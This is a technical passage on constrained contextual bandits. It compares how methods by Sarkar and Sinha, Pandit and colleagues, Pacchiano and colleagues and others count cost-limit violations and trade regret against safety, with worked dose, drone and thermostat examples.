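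### How safe is the safe benchmark?

When the limit is above zero, the benchmark policy can itself cause harm. If the limit in the three-action example is 0.25, the best policy takes the unsafe action a quarter of the time and the good safe action otherwise. It earns $0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.6=0.7$ per round. Bollini and colleagues note that the best safe choice is usually a mixture like this.

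Unlike a limit on cost, a fixed penalty in the reward cannot reliably produce this mixture by itself. If each unit of cost lowers the reward by less than 0.4, the unsafe action is always best, and if it lowers the reward by more, the good safe action is always best. At exactly 0.4 the two actions are equally good, so every mixture of them is equally good too.

The limit may apply to the average over contexts or to every context separately. The two differ in a version of the running example where harm is a separate cost instead of part of the reward. Committing then has a reward of 1 in every context and a cost of 1 in dangerous contexts, which are one in ten.

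| Limit | What the safe benchmark does in dangerous contexts | Total reward | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on average over contexts | Always commits | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 in every context | Commits with probability 0.1 | 9,100 | 100 |
| 0 | Always abstains | 9,000 | 0 |

Under the average limit, a policy can cause a disaster in every dangerous context, because the harmless ordinary contexts keep the average low. If the contexts are patients, all the harm could fall on people with one rare condition while the trial stays within its limit.

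The designer also has to choose between a limit for each round and a budget for the whole run. *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) limits the total over the run and assumes that the contexts come independently from one distribution. A footnote explains why that assumption is needed. Suppose the learner has a budget of 5,000 units for 10,000 rounds and uses 1 unit each time it acts. In the first half, the reward for acting is 0.5. In the second half, it is either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, and the learner doesn't know which.

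If the learner spends $s$ units in the first half, its regret is $0.5s$ when the second half is good and $0.5(5{,}000-s)$ when it is bad. One of these is at least 1,250, an eighth of the horizon, so no learner that keeps to the budget can guarantee sublinear regret. Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, prove that to guarantee sublinear regret over $T$ rounds whatever the budget $B$, a learner must be able to overspend, by a factor on the order of $\log(T/B)$. For a budget of 100 and a million rounds, $\log(T/B)$ is about 9. The dilemma disappears if the benchmark has to meet the limit in each round, because it then can't carry an unused allowance for harm into later rounds.

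### Two ways to add up violations

Write $c_t$ for the mean cost of the learner's policy in round $t$. The signed total and the positive-part total are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t-b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\,c_t-b).$$

In the signed total, a round below the limit cancels a violation in another round. The positive-part total counts every round below the limit as 0. If the cost alternates between $b+\varepsilon$ and $b-\varepsilon$, the signed total never exceeds $\varepsilon$, while the positive-part total is $\varepsilon T/2$.

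Between the two lies the worst stretch, the largest signed total over any run of consecutive rounds. Sarkar and Sinha's later method keeps track of it with a counter that goes up and down with the signed excess but never falls below zero:

$$Q_t=\max(0,\;Q_{t-1}+c_t-b).$$

They use the cost the learner observes, so bounding this counter's expected value limits the expected violation over every stretch. The table compares the three measures over 10,000 rounds with a limit of 0.1.

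| Cost per round | Signed total | Worst stretch | Positive-part total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between 0.15 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 250 |
| 0 for 5,000 rounds, then 0.2 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The signed total is 0 in all three rows. The worst stretch is large for a learner that stays below the limit for 5,000 rounds and then breaks it until the total returns to 0, but very small for one that breaks the limit every second round.

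Whether cancellation matters depends on the kind of harm. A factory with a yearly emissions cap can offset a bad week with a good one, but giving the next patient a smaller dose does not help a patient who has received an overdose.

Even the positive-part total averages over the learner's own random choices within a round, so it is less strict than a limit on the cost that actually occurs. For example, with a limit of 0.25, a policy that takes the unsafe action a quarter of the time has no violation, although about one round in four has a cost of 1.

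### Learning the price from past violations

Most methods for this problem turn it back into an ordinary bandit by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward, and then adjust the weight. Slivkins and colleagues use a second learning algorithm to set the weight. Sarkar and Sinha calculate it from the running total of past excess cost. In one version the learner runs SquareCB, the prediction-based method of Foster and Rakhlin, on the score

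$$\text{predicted reward}\;-\;\frac{2Q}{V}\times\text{predicted cost},\qquad V=\sqrt{KTU},$$

where $Q$ is the running total, $K$ is the number of actions and $U$ limits the total squared error of the predictions.

The weight starts at zero, so the learner has to accumulate violations before the weight can affect its choices much. In the three-action example with a limit of 0.25, the unsafe action scores highest until the weight reaches 0.4. With 10,000 rounds and $U=10$, $V$ is about 548, and $Q$ has to reach about 110 for the weight to get that high. Each unsafe round adds 0.75 to $Q$, so even a learner with perfect predictions would take the unsafe action about 146 times before the good safe action scored higher. With a million rounds, it would do so about 1,460 times.

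### A fresh price in each round

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, remove the debt by calculating the weight from current estimates alone. In terms of rewards, each round has four steps:

1. Two prediction methods estimate the reward and the cost of every action.
2. The learner scores each action by its estimated reward minus $\mu$ times its estimated cost, and turns the scores into probabilities as SquareCB does. A larger weight $\mu$ never raises the estimated cost of the resulting policy.
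3. If the estimated cost is within the limit at $\mu=0$, the learner ignores cost. Otherwise it searches for the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost down to the limit. The weight may not exceed a cap $\Lambda$.
4. The learner draws an action, observes its reward and cost, and updates both prediction methods.

Suppose the estimates in the three-action example are correct, the limit is 0.25, and SquareCB's parameter $\gamma$ is 100. With no weight on cost, the learner would take the unsafe action with probability 0.96. The search ends at a weight of 0.41, where the learner takes the unsafe action with probability 0.25, the good safe action with probability 0.73, and the poor one with probability 0.02.

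Sometimes no single weight makes the estimated cost equal the limit. With a limit of 0.5, for example, the estimated cost drops from 0.64 to 0.33 as the weight passes 0.4, because the unsafe action is no longer the favoured one. The learner then randomizes between the policies just before and just after the drop, in proportions that make the average estimated cost exactly 0.5.

Under this rule, low costs in earlier rounds don't allow the learner to exceed the limit later. But how well the learner meets the limit depends on how well it can predict costs, and at the start it can hardly predict them. It also has to know how often each context occurs to average costs over contexts.

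### The Slater margin

The cap $\Lambda$ depends on the Slater margin $\delta$, which is defined so that some policy has a mean cost at least $\delta$ below the limit $b$. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.25 because the safe actions have no cost. Pandit and colleagues set the cap at $2/\delta$, which is 8 here.

The true price of the limit, $\lambda^*$, is the reward the benchmark would gain for each unit of a small increase in the limit. In the example $\lambda^*$ is 0.4, because moving 0.01 of probability from the good safe action to the unsafe one adds 0.004 to the reward and 0.01 to the cost. The price can't exceed $1/\delta$, because switching from the benchmark to the policy with slack $\delta$ gives up at most 1 in reward, and at a higher price the $\delta$ saved in cost would be worth more than 1. A cap of $2/\delta$ is therefore always high enough, even if the learner doesn't know $\lambda^*$.

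If harm cannot be negative, a limit of zero leaves no margin, because no policy can go below it. This method therefore does not apply when the designer wants no disasters at all.

### Regret and violation together

Pandit and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\text{Reg}(T)\le O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{KT\,\text{Reg}_{\text{Sq}}(T)}}{\delta}\right),\qquad \text{Viol}(T)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{KT\,\text{Reg}_{\text{Sq}}(T)}\right),$$

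where $\text{Viol}(T)$ is the positive-part total and $\text{Reg}_{\text{Sq}}(T)$ is the error of the prediction methods. A small margin raises the regret bound but not the order of the violation bound.

The proof first bounds a combination of the two:

$$\text{Reg}(T)+\Lambda\,\text{Viol}(T)\;\le\;\text{a term of order }\sqrt{T}.$$

This inequality alone does not limit violations, because a very negative regret could offset a very large violation. Pandit and colleagues rule that out by showing that a policy can beat the safe benchmark only by exceeding the limit, and then only by a limited amount:

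$$r(p_t)-r(\pi^*)\;\le\;\lambda^*\max(0,\,c_t-b).$$

In the example, always taking the unsafe action exceeds the limit by 0.75 and beats the benchmark by 0.3, which is $0.4\times 0.75$. Regret is therefore at least $-\lambda^*\,\text{Viol}(T)$. The cap is larger than $\lambda^*$, so a large violation would push the combined total above its bound.

The same inequality limits how much regret unsafe rounds can hide. With a limit of 0.25, a learner that alternates between the unsafe and the poor safe action for 10,000 rounds has a regret of 1,000. Its poor rounds alone fall short by 2,500, and its unsafe rounds hide the other 1,500. Its violation is 3,750, and 0.4 times that is 1,500. In general, the regret from the rounds that fall short of the benchmark is at most

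$$\text{Reg}(T)+\frac{\text{Viol}(T)}{\delta}.$$

Low regret and low violation therefore imply that the learner also took few very unrewarding actions, provided that $\delta$ is not tiny.

The guarantees are useful only over long horizons. The three-action example shows this when the limit is 0.25, each prediction method has 1,000 candidate functions, and the unspecified constant in the prediction error is assumed to be 1. Over a million rounds, the explicit bounds, which hold with 95 per cent probability, are about 81,000 for violation and 323,000 for regret. Always taking the good safe action would give a regret of only 100,000 and no violation. Over 10,000 rounds, the violation bound is about 8,100, which is more than the 7,500 that always taking the unsafe action would cause.

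### Limits in every context, and contexts in any order

Pandit and colleagues also consider a limit that applies to each context separately. The learner calculates the weight from the current context alone, so it doesn't need to know how often each context occurs, and an adversary may choose the contexts. The bounds have the same order. But every context must have an option that stays below the limit by $\delta$. For a machine, that option might be a fallback controller that is safe in all conditions.

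Sarkar and Sinha also allow contexts in any order, and they need no Slater margin. The rates in the table show only the dependence on the horizon and $\delta$, and omit logarithmic factors.

| Result | What the benchmark must do | Regret | Violation | How violations add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Sinha | Meet the limit on average in every context | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | Signed |
| Sarkar and Sinha | Use only actions whose cost never exceeds the limit | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | Positive part |
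| Pandit and colleagues | Meet the limit on average over contexts | $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | Positive part |
| Pandit and colleagues | Meet the limit on average in every context | $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | Positive part |

For a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32 times $\sqrt{T}$. The $T^{3/4}$ rate is slower partly because regret can be negative. Sarkar and Sinha's proof must allow for regret as low as $-2T$, and they show that both rates would improve to $\sqrt{T}$ if the learner's regret were never negative.

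The faster rate in the second row requires a weaker benchmark, one that never takes an unsafe action. To prove this rate, Sarkar and Sinha replace every negative excess with 0, so rounds under the limit can't cancel rounds over it. Their result fits a limit of zero. For limits above zero, Pandit and colleagues object that this replacement enforces a stricter limit than the designer asked for, since it also counts permitted mixtures of safe and unsafe actions as violations.

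According to Pandit and colleagues, an October 2026 revision of Sarkar and Sinha's work also bounds the positive-part violation, using a different technique, but does not bound the regret that unsafe rounds hide.

### A drone and a thermostat

Pandit and colleagues tested their method in two simulations in which the learner chooses a controller and lets it run for a whole episode. In the first, a drone has to climb to 1 metre despite random disturbances. The learner sees the drone's starting state and the weight of its load, drawn from 600 possible starts, and picks one of six controllers. Fast controllers keep the drone close to the planned path but let it rise too far above the target. The loss is the tracking error, and the cost is the overshoot, which may average at most 1.75 cm.

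In the second example, the learner sees the day's weather forecast and picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a building. The loss is the energy used. The cost is discomfort, measured as degrees outside a comfortable range multiplied by hours. The limit is 10 degree-hours per day.

The experiments compared the new method with Sarkar and Sinha's and with a primal-dual method, which raises the weight a little when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Each method had ten runs, with 200,000 episodes for the drone simulation and 50,000 for the building. In both simulations, the new method's positive-part violation was between a ninth and a sixth of the other methods'. Its positive-part regret on the drone was 57, compared with 88 for Sarkar and Sinha's method and 94 for the primal-dual one. On the building, it had the lowest regret from about episode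 7,000.

On the drone, the rival methods took about 10,000 episodes to settle, while the new method settled within 1,000. More than half of the rivals' violation came from before they settled. They also had lower regret than the new method at the start, because they were exceeding the limit. Afterwards, their weights kept fluctuating, and their policies crossed the limit about four times as often as the new method's on the drone and nine times as often on the building.

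A further test produced negative regret in practice. Pandit and colleagues lowered the cap on the weight to 0.1, below the weight's true value of 0.31 for the building. Average discomfort stayed near 29 degree-hours, almost three times the limit, for all 20,000 episodes. The average loss was 0.057, compared with 0.099 for the safe benchmark, so the regret was about −840.

No policy can bring the drone's average overshoot below about 0.44 cm, so a limit of 0.5 cm leaves almost no margin. Over 20,000 episodes, regret was 104 at that limit and 2 at a limit of 2 cm.

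These results favour a fresh weight over one that has to build up, but both limits on average harm are mild. A drone controller that ignores overshoot exceeds its target by only about 2 cm on average, and the 50,000 days in the building amount to 137 years. The theory also bases the amount of exploration on error bounds that nobody knows in practice, so Pandit and colleagues tuned it in separate trial runs, as they did for the rival methods. Those trial runs could also do harm in a setting where harm is serious.

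### Violations can still accumulate

If the positive-part total grows sublinearly, the average violation per round goes to zero, but the total may keep growing. In the running example with a limit of zero and a cost of 1 for each disaster, the positive-part total is the expected number of disasters. A bound of exactly $\sqrt{T}$ therefore allows a disaster in every perfect-square round, as in the earlier example of a learner with sublinear regret.

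Like total regret, the positive-part total doesn't show how large the individual violations were. A total of 1,000 over a million rounds could come from 1,000 deaths, or from an excess of 0.001 in every round, which might be within the measuring instrument's error.

Bollini and colleagues call a constraint soft if the learner only has to keep the positive-part total sublinear, and hard if it has to meet the limit in every round with high probability. Under a hard constraint, the learner must start with a strictly safe strategy because it has no data in the first round.

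## What does it cost to be safe in every round?

A stage-wise constraint is a cost limit that applies separately in each round. To meet it from the first round, a learner needs a safe action to start with and a way to learn about the other actions without taking them at full strength. Many algorithms that respect such a constraint assume the best about rewards and the worst about costs.

### One round with a linear model

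*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) describes each action by a list of $d$ numbers. The action's mean reward and mean cost are both linear functions of these numbers, with coefficients that the learner must estimate. The set of available actions can change from round to round, which is how contexts enter the model. One safe action is always available, and the learner knows its reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$. The slack $b-c_0$ is the amount by which this cost falls below the limit $b$. The Slater margin also required some policy to have slack, but here the learner must know a specific action that has it.

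Each round has four steps:

1. The learner estimates the reward and cost of every available action from past rounds, with a margin for error around each estimate.
2. It discards every action whose highest plausible cost is above the limit. The safe action always remains.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest plausible reward.
4. It observes the reward and cost of that action and updates its estimates.

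Suppose a doctor can give any dose of treatment A or any dose of treatment B, but not both. Reward and cost are proportional to the dose, so giving nothing is a safe action with a reward and cost of 0. The limit is 0.4, and the data so far support these estimates for a full dose:

| Treatment | Plausible reward | Plausible cost | Largest dose that is surely safe | Highest plausible reward at that dose |
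|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.50 |

By these figures the learner gives 0.8 of a dose of A. But suppose a full dose of B really has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.4, which makes it the best safe action. The learner has too little information about B to safely give more than half a dose, and half a dose looks worse than A even on the most optimistic estimate. So it keeps choosing A and never learns more about B. If its central estimates for A are right, it loses about 0.28 in reward every round, and its regret grows linearly.

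Pacchiano and colleagues solve this problem by widening the margin for rewards but not for costs. They multiply the reward margin by

$$1+\frac{2(1-r_0)}{b-c_0},$$

which is 6 in this example. The highest figure for a full dose becomes $0.7+6\times 0.05=1.0$ for A and $0.75+6\times 0.25=2.25$ for B. At the permitted doses, that is 0.8 for A and about 1.13 for B, so the learner tries half a dose of B. This has a mean cost of only 0.2, and the permitted dose rises as the cost estimate improves. The factor is large enough that the chosen action always looks at least as good as the best safe action really is, even while the learner can't yet tell that the best one is safe.

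### How regret depends on the slack

The wider margin makes the learner explore more, which raises its regret. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret against the safe benchmark is at most of order

$$\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{b-c_0}\right)d\sqrt{T},$$

ignoring logarithms. Without a cost limit, the usual bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}$. The table sets the constant to 1 and uses $d=2$ and a million rounds, for which the usual bound is 2,000.

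| Reward of the safe action | Slack | Regret bound | Largest possible regret of always taking the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 202,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 22,000 | 100,000 |

The slack determines how far the learner can move away from the safe action at first. If the safe action does no harm and a full dose of a new treatment could do 1 unit of harm, a slack of 0.01 limits the learner to a hundredth of a dose. The effect is then a hundredth as strong but the noise is the same, so the learner needs about 10,000 times as many observations to measure the effect equally well. Meanwhile, its reward is little higher than the safe action's.

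Some of this loss is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, every algorithm has a regret on some problem of at least

$$\max\left(\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{8e^2},\;\frac{1-r_0}{21(b-c_0)^2}\right).$$

If the safe action has a reward of 0, the second term is about 476 for a slack of 0.01 and 47,600 for a slack of 0.001. The paper leaves open whether the square of the slack is the right dependence.

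If the learner knows that an action is safe but not how safe, it can start by repeating that action until it has a good enough estimate of the slack.

Thompson sampling can also satisfy a limit in every round. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) prove a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ for such a version, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the known bound for linear Thompson sampling without a limit. In simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues, their algorithm had lower regret than this one, and learning was harder when the limit was tighter.

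### When an action is all or nothing

The doctor could test treatment B safely because half a dose was available. The regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues likewise requires that the learner be able to take any action between the safe action and each of the others. They point out that if the actions are unrelated, no algorithm can guarantee that every action it takes is within the limit. The learner finds out an action's cost only by taking it, and the safe action gives no information about the rest.

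The running example has this difficulty because the learner can't commit to an action only partially, such as by a tenth. Abstaining protects it but does not give it a safe way to explore.

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues had earlier used a weaker limit in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), on the expected cost of the learner's random choice rather than the cost of the action it draws. If a disaster has cost 1 and the limit is 0.01, a learner that doesn't know what kind of context it is in may explore by committing with probability 0.01, which causes a disaster in about one in a hundred dangerous rounds. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) calls such safe mixtures a standard device and uses them for reward and cost functions that need not be linear.

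For $K$ unrelated actions and no contexts, the 2020 bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}/(b-c_0)$. With two actions and a slack $b-c_0$ of 0.01, this is about 14,000 over 10,000 rounds, which is more than always abstaining could lose. Over a million rounds, it is about 141,000.

### Exploring among small actions first

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) considers a learner that never observes its cost. The cost depends in a known way on the same unknown coefficients as the reward, so the learner can learn about the cost from reward data. One of the paper's examples is managing electricity demand without overloading the power grid.

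The learner knows how large the coefficients can be, so it can identify a set of actions small enough to be safe. It begins by choosing at random among these. Once it has learned enough about the coefficients, it switches to the same combination of optimism and pessimism.

The slack in their result is that of the best safe action, not the learner's starting action. If this slack is positive and the learner knows it, regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. If it is zero or unknown, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, with a constant of 1, regret would be 1,000 in the first case and the bound would be 10,000 in the second. The length of the required exploration grows with the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack makes exploration about four times as long.

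The better rate applies only when the limit has no effect on which action is best. Rewards and costs are linear in this model, and the set of actions is convex. If a better action existed beyond the limit, the learner could improve on any action below the limit by moving part of the way towards it. The best safe action would therefore lie at the limit, with no slack.

Amani and colleagues left open whether the $T^{2/3}$ rate could be improved. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) reports that a modified version of its own algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ in their setting.

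### Paying for mistakes out of savings

A company that tests new versions of its website may care less about any single visitor than about its total revenue. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a firm that can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind its usual revenue at any time. Its existing website is the default action, with a mean reward of $\mu_0$. In every round $t$, the learner's total must satisfy

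$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

where $\mu_{a_s}$ is the mean reward of the action in round $s$ and $\alpha$ is the share the firm is willing to lose. The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget.

Suppose $\mu_0$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The learner must average a reward of at least 0.45 per round, so each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. A round with an action that yields no reward uses up 0.45. Nine default rounds therefore offset one zero-reward round, and after 900 default rounds the learner could take the zero-reward action 100 times in a row.

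The simplest strategy is to take the default action until the budget covers all the losses that later learning could cause. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example. Their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between building up the budget and exploring. In each round, the learner uses an ordinary UCB rule to select a candidate action. It takes that action if a cautious estimate of the resulting budget is not negative, and otherwise takes the default.

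This adds a fixed amount to the worst-case regret, up to logarithms, instead of multiplying it. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an action falls short of the best one by $\Delta$ and the default falls short by $\Delta_0$. UCB tries the action about $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, and each try uses up less than $\Delta-\Delta_0$ of the budget. Each default round restores $\alpha\mu_0$ and has a regret of $\Delta_0$. The regret from replacing what the tries used up is therefore at most

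$$\frac{2\ln T}{\Delta^2}\times(\Delta-\Delta_0)\times\frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\;\le\;\frac{\ln T}{2\alpha\mu_0},$$

because $(\Delta-\Delta_0)\Delta_0$ is never more than $\Delta^2/4$. With ten alternatives to the default and a million rounds, this comes to about 1,400. An ordinary worst-case bound of $\sqrt{KT}$ would be about 3,200, and multiplying it by 20 gives about 63,000. The calculation leaves out the extra default rounds that the learner needs because it only has a cautious estimate of its budget. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an additive penalty in the worst case, even if the limit applies only at the end of the run.

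According to Amani and colleagues, the version for linear contextual bandits by Kazerouni and co-authors (2017) also requires the learner's total reward to always stay above a fixed fraction of a baseline's total.

A limit on total shortfall can also permit disasters, because the permitted shortfall grows over time. In the running example, suppose the baseline commits in ordinary contexts only, and the learner may fall 10 per cent behind it. Over 10,000 rounds the baseline earns 9,000, so the permitted shortfall is 900, less than the 1,000 lost in one disaster. After 100,000 rounds, the permitted shortfall is 9,000, enough for nine disasters. Wu and colleagues assume mean rewards between 0 and 1, so their model contains no such losses, but the same calculation would apply.

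*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) requires every decision to have a mean reward of at least a given fraction of the baseline's, so the learner can't use earlier gains to offset a bad decision. In the main example, farmers try out new treatments on their fields, and one farmer's good harvest can't make up for another's ruined one. The learner knows a baseline policy but doesn't need to know a safe action. At least one action must be as good as the baseline's average, but if the baseline mixes several actions, the learner doesn't know which of them are good enough. The expected number of violations is therefore of order $d$, up to logarithms, rather than zero.

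### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

A limit on mean cost can permit frequent harm. If an action's mean cost is exactly at the limit and the noise is symmetric, the realized cost exceeds the limit in half of all rounds. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the realized cost. Their learner sees a context $x_t$, such as a patient's test results, and chooses a dose $a_t$ between 0 and 1. The reward and cost are

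$$R_t=g(a_t)\,\big(r(x_t)+\xi^r_t\big),\qquad C_t=g(a_t)\,\big(c(x_t)+\xi^c_t\big).$$

Here $r(x_t)$ and $c(x_t)$ are the mean reward and cost of a full dose, and $\xi^r_t$ and $\xi^c_t$ are noise. The known function $g$ rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at a full dose. A larger dose raises both the mean and the variability of the cost.

The cost must stay within the limit $b$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ in each round. It exceeds $b$ only if the noise is greater than $b/g(a_t)-c(x_t)$. For sub-Gaussian noise of width $\kappa$, the probability that the noise exceeds $m$ is at most $e^{-m^2/2\kappa^2}$, which equals $\delta$ when $m=\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$. A dose $a$ is therefore safe if

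$$g(a)\left(c(x_t)+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right)\le b.$$

The value of $c(x_t)$ is unknown, so the learner uses the highest plausible value. If the highest plausible reward is positive, it gives the largest dose that passes the test, and otherwise it gives none. A dose of zero has no cost, so it serves as the known safe action. The learner can start with a positive dose because an upper limit on the mean cost is known.

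For example, suppose $g(a)=a$, the limit is 0.5, $\kappa$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.01. If a full dose could have a mean cost of up to 1, the first dose is $0.5/(1+0.61)\approx 0.31$. If the true mean cost of a full dose is 0.5, the dose rises towards 0.45 as the learner collects data.

In this model, a hundredth of a dose reveals as much about toxicity as a full dose, because dividing the observed cost by $g(a_t)$ gives $c(x_t)+\xi^c_t$, with the same noise for every dose above zero. If the measuring instrument added noise of its own, tiny doses would reveal far less, as they do in the linear model with a fixed noise level.

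With fixed bounds on the contexts and coefficients, regret in the linear case is at most of order $(1+1/b)\,d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. The bound does not depend on $\delta$, because the benchmark must meet the same limit on realized cost. A stricter $\delta$ lowers the doses of both the learner and the benchmark, and regret does not count the reward that both lose as a result.

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that limits only expected cost, using simulations of 10,000 rounds and ten limits between 0.1 and 1. Their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds, while the other exceeded it in 13 to 24 per cent. They acknowledge that the other algorithm was not designed to limit realized cost. They don't compare the rewards the two algorithms earned, so the results don't show how much reward is lost in exchange for the extra safety.

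### One round or the whole run

A failure probability of 0.01 per round permits an average of 100 violations over 10,000 rounds. If every round had exactly this risk, independently of the others, the chance of no violations would be about 1 in $10^{44}$.

The learner can limit the chance of any violation during the run to 0.01 by dividing that probability equally among the 10,000 rounds, which allows a risk of $0.01/10{,}000=0.000001$ in each. The union bound guarantees this limit, just as it limited the total risk of catastrophe for a learner with a mentor. The factor $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ in the noise margin then rises from about 3.0 to 5.3.

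The next table uses the same dose example, with a mean cost of 0.5 and a mean reward of 1 for a full dose. It shows what someone who knew these means could earn under each limit over 10,000 rounds.

| Limit | Largest safe dose | Total mean reward | Violations permitted on average | Expected violations if the noise is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On mean cost only | 1 | 10,000 | No limit | 5,000 |
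| On realized cost, $\delta=0.01$ per round | 0.45 | about 4,500 | 100 | about 12 |
| On realized cost, $\delta=0.000001$ per round | 0.32 | about 3,200 | 0.01 | about 0.0007 |

Each row describes the benchmark for its own limit, so the benchmark's regret is 0 in all three cases. Under the strictest limit, the benchmark earns less than a third of the reward available under the limit on mean cost. Most of that loss comes from limiting realized cost instead of mean cost, and extending the protection from one round to the whole run reduces the reward by another 1,300. Normal noise would cause fewer violations than permitted, because the margin has to work for every sub-Gaussian distribution of the same width.

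The learner's estimates can also be wrong. Dragazis and Pacchiano use a separate probability $\delta'$ for an error in any round. If the estimates fail, the learner may exceed the limit far more often than $\delta$ allows. The chance of any violation during a run of $T$ rounds is therefore at most $T\delta+\delta'$. With $\delta=0.000001$, 10,000 rounds and $\delta'=0.01$, this bound is 2 per cent.

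Pacchiano and colleagues also guarantee that, with high probability, no action taken during the whole run has a mean cost above the limit. Any number of the realized costs may still exceed the limit.

### What the guarantees assume

Methods that start with small actions and gradually increase them rely on a model to predict how harmful larger ones would be. In the dose example, the learner starts at 0.31 and moves up towards 0.45. If toxicity rose suddenly at a dose of 0.4, the earlier data would show no sign of it, and the learner's margin for error would shrink as it approached the threshold.

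Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested their algorithm on measurements from lithium-ion batteries, treating current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and then treated its coefficients as the true ones. The contexts are realistic, but the experiment can't show what happens when the cost model is wrong.

The learner also has to start with an action that is actually safe. A default treatment that has worked for years may be safe for the usual patients but harmful to a new group. If its harm to that group is already above the limit, being cautious about other actions doesn't protect them.

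The noise margin is manageable only because sub-Gaussian noise has light tails. Keeping the risk over a billion rounds to 1 per cent requires a factor of only about 7.1. If the designer knows only the standard deviation of the noise, the best general bound on the probability that the noise exceeds $k$ standard deviations is $1/(1+k^2)$. The factor is then about 10 for $\delta=0.01$ and 1,000 for $\delta=0.000001$. In the dose example, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest safe dose falls to about 0.0025, and the total reward over 10,000 rounds falls to about 25.

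Rare disasters are difficult to handle even when their size is limited. In the rare-disaster example, a loss of 100,000 occurs once in 10,000 tries. If we treat that loss as a cost, it is technically sub-Gaussian, but the smallest valid $\kappa$ is about 23,000, while the standard deviation is only about 1,000. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest replacing an unknown $\kappa$ with a valid upper estimate. The learner can't get one from its early data here, because those data usually contain no disaster.
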